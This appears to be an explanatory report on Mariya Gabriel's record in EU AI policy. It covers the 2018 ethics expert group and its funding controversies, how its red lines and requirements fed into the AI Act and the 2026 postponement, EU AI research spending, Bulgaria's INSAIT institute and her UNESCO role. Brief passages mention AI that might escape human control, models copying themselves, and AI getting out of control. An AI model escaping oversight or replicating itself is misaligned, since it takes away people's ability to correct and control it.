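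EUobserver found that at least nine of the expert group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions that received funding from large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and Google paid for Andrea Renda's chair at the College of Europe. Both men denied that the money had influenced their advice. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data.

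A member's funding is a poor guide to how that member behaved. The digital rights group Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it pushed for red lines and regulation. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, gave EUobserver a more persuasive explanation: academics critical of the industry are less likely to apply for posts it funds, so funding can affect who gives advice even if it doesn't change anyone's views.

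Industry did not win every dispute. When Google's representative suggested copying part of the company's own ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused.

An EU spokesperson defended the group's composition to EUobserver, citing its range of expertise and views, and said it had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics. None of these accounts includes a reply from Gabriel.

### Smuha's defence

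The fullest defence comes from Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission. She argued that criticism of the Guidelines for being voluntary was misdirected. The Commission had asked for a non-binding text, and the members had adopted it by consensus, with no dissent. The Guidelines also explicitly state that they are not meant to replace or discourage regulation.

The absence of dissents matters somewhat, because Metzinger could have written one. But a member who finds a text disappointing and also thinks it is the best available has a good reason to sign it. The argument about the mandate is a better defence of the experts than of the Commission, which chose to ask for voluntary guidelines first.

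Her point that disagreements often cut across the interest groups is based on disputes over long-term risks and the principle of beneficence, so it does not answer Metzinger's account of the red lines. But Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, worked for a company, which gives her view some support even there.

She added that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. This was formally true, but Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, had told the Parliament that his department planned no AI law during that mandate. He said so before the expert group first met, which weakens the idea that the ethics debate caused the delay. The debate may still have given the Commission something to show while it waited.

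### The quarrel over long-term risks

Metzinger and others wanted the Guidelines to cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can. They had written a section about AI that might one day escape human control or develop consciousness or a morality of its own. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician from outside the group, helped Metzinger draft some of it. Metzinger conceded that such outcomes were very unlikely, but thought it wrong to ignore them.

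Others considered the scenarios unrealistic and did not want an official text to present them as risks. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta. Smuha reports that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Most agreed that somebody should assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether these included AGI and machines that make their own moral judgments. The section was cut to a footnote, which records that some members thought they did and many others did not.

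Here the pressure came from academics, as one would expect from Smuha's defence. Their threat to leave worked, as Metzinger says industry's had.

The risks get more serious treatment in the AI Act than in the footnote. During the negotiations the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping a model aligned with human intentions. Legislators did not have to decide whether AGI was possible, because the duties depend on a model's capabilities and reach. The Act does not mention artificial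 consciousness, another of Metzinger's concerns.

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on these models and their systemic risks, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that companies sit in a separate forum of 174 members, alongside academics and civil society. This arrangement avoids one weakness of the 2018 group, whose members had to both supply expertise and represent interests.

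The older complaint has returned. Thirteen experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply with the AI Act, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had found that model providers were invited to special workshops with the chairs. But this code supplements a law, so a provider that ignores it still has to meet the legal duties.

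### From recommendations to a law

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for the expert group's proposals on regulation. The group suspended that work in November 2018 because the ethics text was running late. Klöver and Fanta saw the pause as a gain for industry, but the pause was short. The group published its recommendations, its second document, on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines.

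In them, the experts asked the Commission to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". They also asked it to consider requiring traceability, audits and pre-use checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Pachl thought the passages on regulation were "watered-down". Even so, these requests make it unlikely that the group existed only to prevent law.

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then about to become Commission President, promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office in December. On 19 February 2020, within the 100 days, the Commission published a White Paper for consultation on possible legislation, but it did not propose a bill.

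Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, criticized the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They complained that the Commission had written it without direct input from the experts, who learned of it from the press. They called the group's few ethicists "a fig leaf". They praised the plan to check AI systems before sale, but objected that it covered only "high-risk" sectors, because the same software can cause harm in any sector. The White Paper also left out autonomous weapons.

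By then Gabriel had moved to the research portfolio. Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, led the work on the law. They presented the proposal in April 2021, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* recounts. Gabriel shared in the decision only as a member of the Commission. The Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year.

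The strongest version of Metzinger's charge, that ethics would replace law, proved wrong. The charge that the Guidelines delayed legislation is harder to judge. Two years passed between the Guidelines and the proposal, and more than three between the proposal and the Act. The Guidelines could explain at most part of the first gap. Corporate Europe Observatory documents heavy lobbying by technology companies during the second, when they could oppose the bill directly and no longer needed a debate about ethics.

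### What became of the four red lines

The Commission's list of banned practices in European Commission's *AI Act* covers some of what Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Left out |
| Citizen scoring | No public body or company may score people's behaviour or traits and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion | Banned |
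| Identification by face | Police may not use it live in public places, apart from exceptions such as finding missing people or stopping an imminent attack; other remote identification is high-risk; nobody may build face databases by indiscriminately scraping images | Partly banned, partly restricted |
| Covert AI | Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious; the Act separately bans seriously harmful manipulation | Disclosure required |

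Only citizen scoring became something close to the red line the two men had wanted. The gap is largest on weapons, partly because national security remains the responsibility of member states rather than the EU. Still, the Act shows that outright prohibitions were possible in European AI policy. The Commission now lists nine, including some not among the four, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools.

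### What became of the seven requirements

Most of the requirements reappear as legal duties for high-risk systems. Recruitment software is high-risk, so the maker of a program that sorts job applications will have to examine its data for bias, keep records, explain the system to the employer and design it so that a person can overrule it. The program will also have to meet standards of accuracy and security. These duties correspond to the requirements for human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, and less completely to those for non-discrimination and accountability.

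Under the AI Act, the maker will usually carry out the assessment itself, as it would have under the Guidelines, but an authority can demand the records and impose a fine.

Societal and environmental well-being was not carried into law in the same way. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the seven requirements in its 2021 proposal, and quotes a Commission footnote calling environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". The Guidelines count these as a single requirement, so the quotation explains only one of the two omissions. The final Act encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability and requires providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use.

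In the Act's preamble, *Recital 27*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, recalls the Guidelines and describes their seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" meant to help make AI trustworthy. *Recital 7*, as published by the European Commission, says the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law and help courts to interpret it, but create no duties of their own. An organisation therefore has to follow the Act's articles, and may use the Guidelines for matters the articles don't cover.

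### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 legislators postponed the stage that matters most for the seven requirements. The Parliament voted for the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July. The dates below follow the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

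| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure to people dealing with AI; enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
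| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay was 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products. One official reason was the lack of technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026.

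Critics of the postponement disagree about what was wrong with it. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that the changes closely matched the lobbying demands of large technology companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing them. Either way, the bias checks that the experts recommended in April 2019 will not bind the makers of software that screens job applicants until more than eight and a half years later.

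## Research money, the INSAIT institute and Gabriel's later posts

Other commissioners led the work on the AI Act, but much of the EU's research money for AI passed through departments that reported to Gabriel. Until November 2019 she oversaw DG CONNECT, one of several bodies that managed AI grants under Horizon 2020. In December 2019 she became commissioner for innovation, research, culture, education and youth, which made her responsible for Horizon Europe when it began in 2021.

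### AI4EU, a shared platform for AI

In the 2018 strategy, the Commission announced an "AI-on-demand platform", a single online service where firms and public offices could find AI tools and people who knew how to use them. It chose a consortium called AI4EU to build the platform and granted it EUR 19,999,997.38 for 2019 to 2021, according to the University of Bologna. The French company Thales led the project. HSToday reported that the consortium had 79 member organisations from 21 countries when the project launched.

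*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a service where users could find data, algorithms and experts, and test models before adopting them. A manufacturer with no AI staff could in principle find a ready-made model there, test it and hire someone to adapt it. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *AI4EU*, the consortium also ran eight pilots with industry, set up an "ethical observatory" and created a foundation to continue the work.

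Gabriel presented the project and oversaw the department that handled digital research. In a joint statement carried by EU Reporter, she and Ansip said Europe would benefit fully from AI only if it was "easily usable by all". They promised AI4EU would help bring it to small businesses, companies outside the technology sector and public administrations. Gabriel also announced the funding in Bulgaria, Novinite reported.

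The grant ran out at the end of 2021, but the platform still needed public money. Six further Horizon 2020 projects supported it, according to ActuIA. In its call for these projects, published by CORDIS, the Commission asked applicants to pass on at least EUR 2 million to outside organisations, mostly in sums of EUR 50,000 to EUR 200,000, and to pay particular attention to small firms. A new consortium led by University College Cork, AI4Europe, then received EUR 9 million from Horizon Europe for the platform's next phase, the European Office of Cyprus reported. AI4Europe began work in July 2022, and its aims included finding a way for the platform to support itself. It described the platform mainly as a tool for scientists, which was quite different from what Gabriel and Ansip had promised.

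The Commission planned to serve businesses through a separate grant from Digital Europe, the EU's programme for putting digital technology into use, but this went slowly. In *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of a special report on the EU's AI plans, the independent European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had not yet picked a consortium. The Commission had to repeat the call for proposals and needed extra time to find out what users wanted, which it had not done when preparing the programme. By then AI4EU had already ended.

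The European Commission (2024) replied that building such a platform takes several steps and that it now offered more than 193,000 "AI assets" to researchers and other users. That figure does not show how many small firms found anything useful in the catalogue.

### Digital Europe's AI budget

The Commission proposed Digital Europe in 2018, when Gabriel held the digital policy portfolio. The Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2021, after she had moved to the research portfolio. She therefore shared responsibility for the proposal, but other commissioners finished the negotiations and administered the money.

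The programme has about EUR 2.1 billion for its AI objective from 2021 to 2027. The European Court of Auditors found that by mid-2023 the Commission had opened calls for only 30% of this. The largest amount, EUR 437 million, was for "data spaces", arrangements that let organisations in one field share data. Another EUR 110 million was for four test facilities where companies can try out AI in farming and food, health care, manufacturing and cities. In the Coordinated Plan, the Commission had spoken of up to EUR 1.5 billion for such sites.

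A separate budget of EUR 321 million paid for European Digital Innovation Hubs, the advice centres meant to help firms like the car-parts maker in the 2018 strategy. The Commission had selected 151 hubs by June 2023. The law required the network to exist by April 2022, but most hubs started work in January 2023.

### Horizon Europe and the disputed totals

The Commission proposed Horizon Europe in June 2018, when Carlos Moedas was in charge of research. Gabriel inherited the proposal, was responsible for the Commission's side of the final negotiations, and oversaw the programme for its first two years. She only partly controlled its AI grants, since DG CONNECT and several agencies also managed them.

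The table compares the results with the 2018 targets for the EU's own research money and for total investment.

| Target | Amount | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research money, 2018–2020 | EUR 1.5 billion | EUR 1.4 billion | Signed grants with AI terms in their titles |
| EU research money, 2021–2022 | EUR 2 billion | EUR 1.4 billion | The same |
| EU research money, 2021–2022 | EUR 2 billion | More than EUR 3 billion | Money for AI in calls for proposals, by the Commission's labels |
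| All investment in the EU, 2018–2020 | EUR 20 billion | Above the target | Estimates of public and private spending |

The European Court of Auditors and the European Commission disagree about whether the EU missed its 2021–2022 target by EUR 600 million or beat it by at least EUR 1 billion. The auditors searched the titles of grants from Horizon 2020, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". This would miss a project that used machine learning to study tumours if its title mentioned only tumours. The Commission labels the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe and adds up the money offered in its calls. Its total can therefore include projects in which AI is a minor tool, and money not yet awarded.

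Both counts are defensible, because the Commission never specified how to measure the targets. The auditors' method probably undercounts, since it gives only about EUR 0.4 billion for 2014–2017, compared with the Commission's EUR 1.1 billion. But it is more useful for comparing periods, because the auditors applied it to all of them. By their count, the yearly average rose by about half, from about EUR 470 million in 2018–2020 to EUR 700 million in 2021–2022, even though the EU missed its target in the later period. Some of the rise may reflect a change in labelling, since researchers had more reason to put "artificial intelligence" in a title after 2018.

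The shortfall came mostly from a late start. The Parliament and the Council adopted Horizon Europe in April 2021, the first main work programme followed in June, and the Commission signed very few AI grants that year. The Commission replied that the programme was adopted immediately after the EU agreed on its seven-year budget. If so, the delay is weak evidence against Gabriel, because a research commissioner has little control over the budget talks.

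### What the money achieved

The European Court of Auditors' criticism of how the Commission followed up its grants is closer to Gabriel's responsibilities. The Commission had no performance targets for AI research and, under Horizon 2020, did not check what happened to results after a project ended. In one case the auditors examined, a project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars, the plan for using the results grew from about eight pages to 117, but nothing reached the market. The EU also paid for three separate classifications of AI types, with no coordination between them.

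AI projects in Horizon 2020 produced 0.65 patent applications per EUR 10 million, compared with 0.87 for the whole programme, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Patents are an imperfect measure because much AI research is published as open papers and code. Private funding is a fairer measure because attracting it was one of the plan's stated aims. The EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects, compared with 78% across Horizon 2020, so companies and other partners contributed only slightly more than usual.

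Gabriel's innovation portfolio included the European Innovation Council (EIC), which gives grants to young technology companies and buys shares in them. By the end of 2022, its fund had spent only EUR 43.8 million, or 2.5% of its budget, on shares in AI companies. The auditors blamed a slow start and a reorganisation of the fund. The Commission objected that they had left out grants and the faster pace of 2023. It put the EIC's support for AI companies at over EUR 440 million in 2021–2023, but that figure includes share purchases that the EIC had proposed and not yet made.

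The Commission agreed to revise its investment targets, unchanged since 2018. It refused to set performance targets specifically for AI, arguing that Horizon Europe and Digital Europe already had their own indicators and that the technology changed too fast. It also rejected a broader system for tracking AI spending as too costly, so the next dispute over the totals will probably resemble this one.

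### Europe against the United States and China

The EU exceeded its AI investment target of EUR 20 billion for 2018–2020, but the European Court of Auditors estimated that its shortfall against the United States more than doubled over the same period, to over EUR 10 billion. The target was too low to show whether the plan was working, and the auditors found no documented analysis that justified it.

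The gap in venture capital is similar. In 2023 investors put EUR 55 billion into AI companies in the United States, EUR 18 billion into those in China and EUR 8 billion into those in the EU, according to OECD figures in Science|Business. The EU's total had dropped considerably from 2022. These figures are three years old and leave out what large technology companies spend on their own research and data centres, much of it in the United States.

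Only ten member states had published a national AI strategy by the June 2019 deadline. In mid-2023 the European Court of Auditors counted four that still had none, including Gabriel's home country, Bulgaria. The OECD's Bulgarian volume of *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* accepts a December 2020 government paper as the country's strategy, but notes that the paper has no action plan or timetable.

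### INSAIT

Bulgaria paid for a research institute at Sofia University, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology (INSAIT). The computer scientist Martin Vechev founded it and is its scientific director. Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, helped set it up.

Official sources give three different founding years for INSAIT. The Bulgarian government's *Prime Minister Rossen Jeliazkov* (2025) dates the founding to 2021 and credits Boyko Borissov's government. The OECD gives 2023 in its summary but 2022 in its main text and table. Most likely, the state created the institute in 2021, it was publicly unveiled and began work in 2022, and the 2023 date is a mistake. In 2026 INSAIT counted four years of work, which fits a start in 2022.

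The Bulgarian state promised about EUR 92 million over ten years, and technology companies about EUR 13.8 million, so taxpayers provide about 87% of the total. The state's share is roughly EUR 9 million a year, which is large by Bulgarian standards, since the OECD puts annual public and private spending under the national AI strategy at EUR 5 million to EUR 20 million.

INSAIT's researchers work on subjects including language models, computer vision, robotics, cybersecurity and quantum computing. Their best-known product is BgGPT, launched in January 2024, which the OECD calls the first open-source language model developed specifically for Bulgarian. Users can download it for free and adapt it for translation, document processing or chatbots. The large commercial models also handle Bulgarian, but a ministry can run BgGPT on its own computers instead of sending documents to a foreign company.

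Gabriel spoke in favour of the institute when it opened and hoped it would become Eastern Europe's platform for Nobel laureates (Bulgarian News Agency, *European Commissioner Wishes that INSAIT Become Eastern Europe's Platform for Nobel Laureates*). As the EU's research commissioner, she gave the project some prestige. She was also connected to it politically through Borissov, who led her party and had nominated her to the Commission. But she was not a founder, since Vechev and the Swiss universities supplied the scientific plan, Bulgaria supplied most of the money, and the OECD lists no EU grant in the institute's funding.

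Support for INSAIT has survived several changes of government. Prime Minister Rossen Jeliazkov praised it in May 2025 as a "successful and sustainable model". In 2026 two ministers in Rumen Radev's new government made their first official visit to the institute. One of them, innovation minister Ivan Vasilev, called it "a strategic project for Bulgaria", according to INSAIT. The government wants to increase INSAIT's public funding and use its AI in the civil service. INSAIT reported that Radev also met Vechev. Education minister Georgi Valchev, who attended that meeting, had been rector of Sofia University a year earlier, so the institute has an ally in the government.

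Vasilev is relying on more than INSAIT. In May 2026 he also named the Discoverer supercomputer, a planned computing centre called BRAIN++, and GATE, an older Bulgarian institute for big data and AI, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Advances as Regional AI Centre* (2026). Most of the praise for INSAIT comes from the institute or from the governments that fund it, so it is better evidence of political support than of scientific results.

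### Foreign minister and UNESCO official

Gabriel resigned from the Commission on 15 May 2023 to try to form a government in Bulgaria. The attempt failed, and in June she became deputy prime minister and foreign minister in a coalition under Nikolai Denkov. The partners had agreed that she would replace him as prime minister after nine months, but they disagreed about the terms and she left office in April 2024. BgGPT came out during this period, but the ministries for electronic governance and innovation were mainly responsible for AI policy.

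From November 2024 she was president of the Robert Schuman Institute, a training centre for centre-right politicians in Budapest. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's biography, *Mariya Gabriel*, credits her with "launching" Europe's AI strategy, which is true only in the sense that she helped to present it.

On 1 March 2026 she became UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information. Her sector covers freedom of expression, the safety of journalists, media development, access to information and digital policies, according to BTA's *Mariya Gabriel to Serve as Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information*. AI affects all of these, for example when people use it to make false news reports, but AI ethics is not on the list. A different sector, Social and Human Sciences, led the drafting of UNESCO's main text on AI ethics, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial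 Intelligence.

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation unanimously in 2021, two years after the EU's Guidelines and before Gabriel arrived. Like the Guidelines, it is not binding. It covers privacy and the effects of AI on democracy and the environment, and warns that a few states or companies could come to control the technology.

UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, has been its main public voice on AI in 2026. In an interview in Noovo Info's *L'UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l'IA* (2026), he said AI might get out of control if nobody intervened, and proposed UNESCO as a "moderator" of the global debate. He said UNESCO was helping more than 80 governments prepare for AI. The United States, where many leading AI companies are based, will leave the organisation on 31 December.

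Gabriel's own work on AI at UNESCO has been less visible. In early June 2026 she received Mohamed Ben Amor, the head of AICTO, an Arab organisation for information technology, in Paris. They discussed AI governance, digital training and the ethical use of new technologies, according to AICTO (2026). She had spoken about these subjects as a commissioner, but the list of topics does not show what position she took on them at the meeting.
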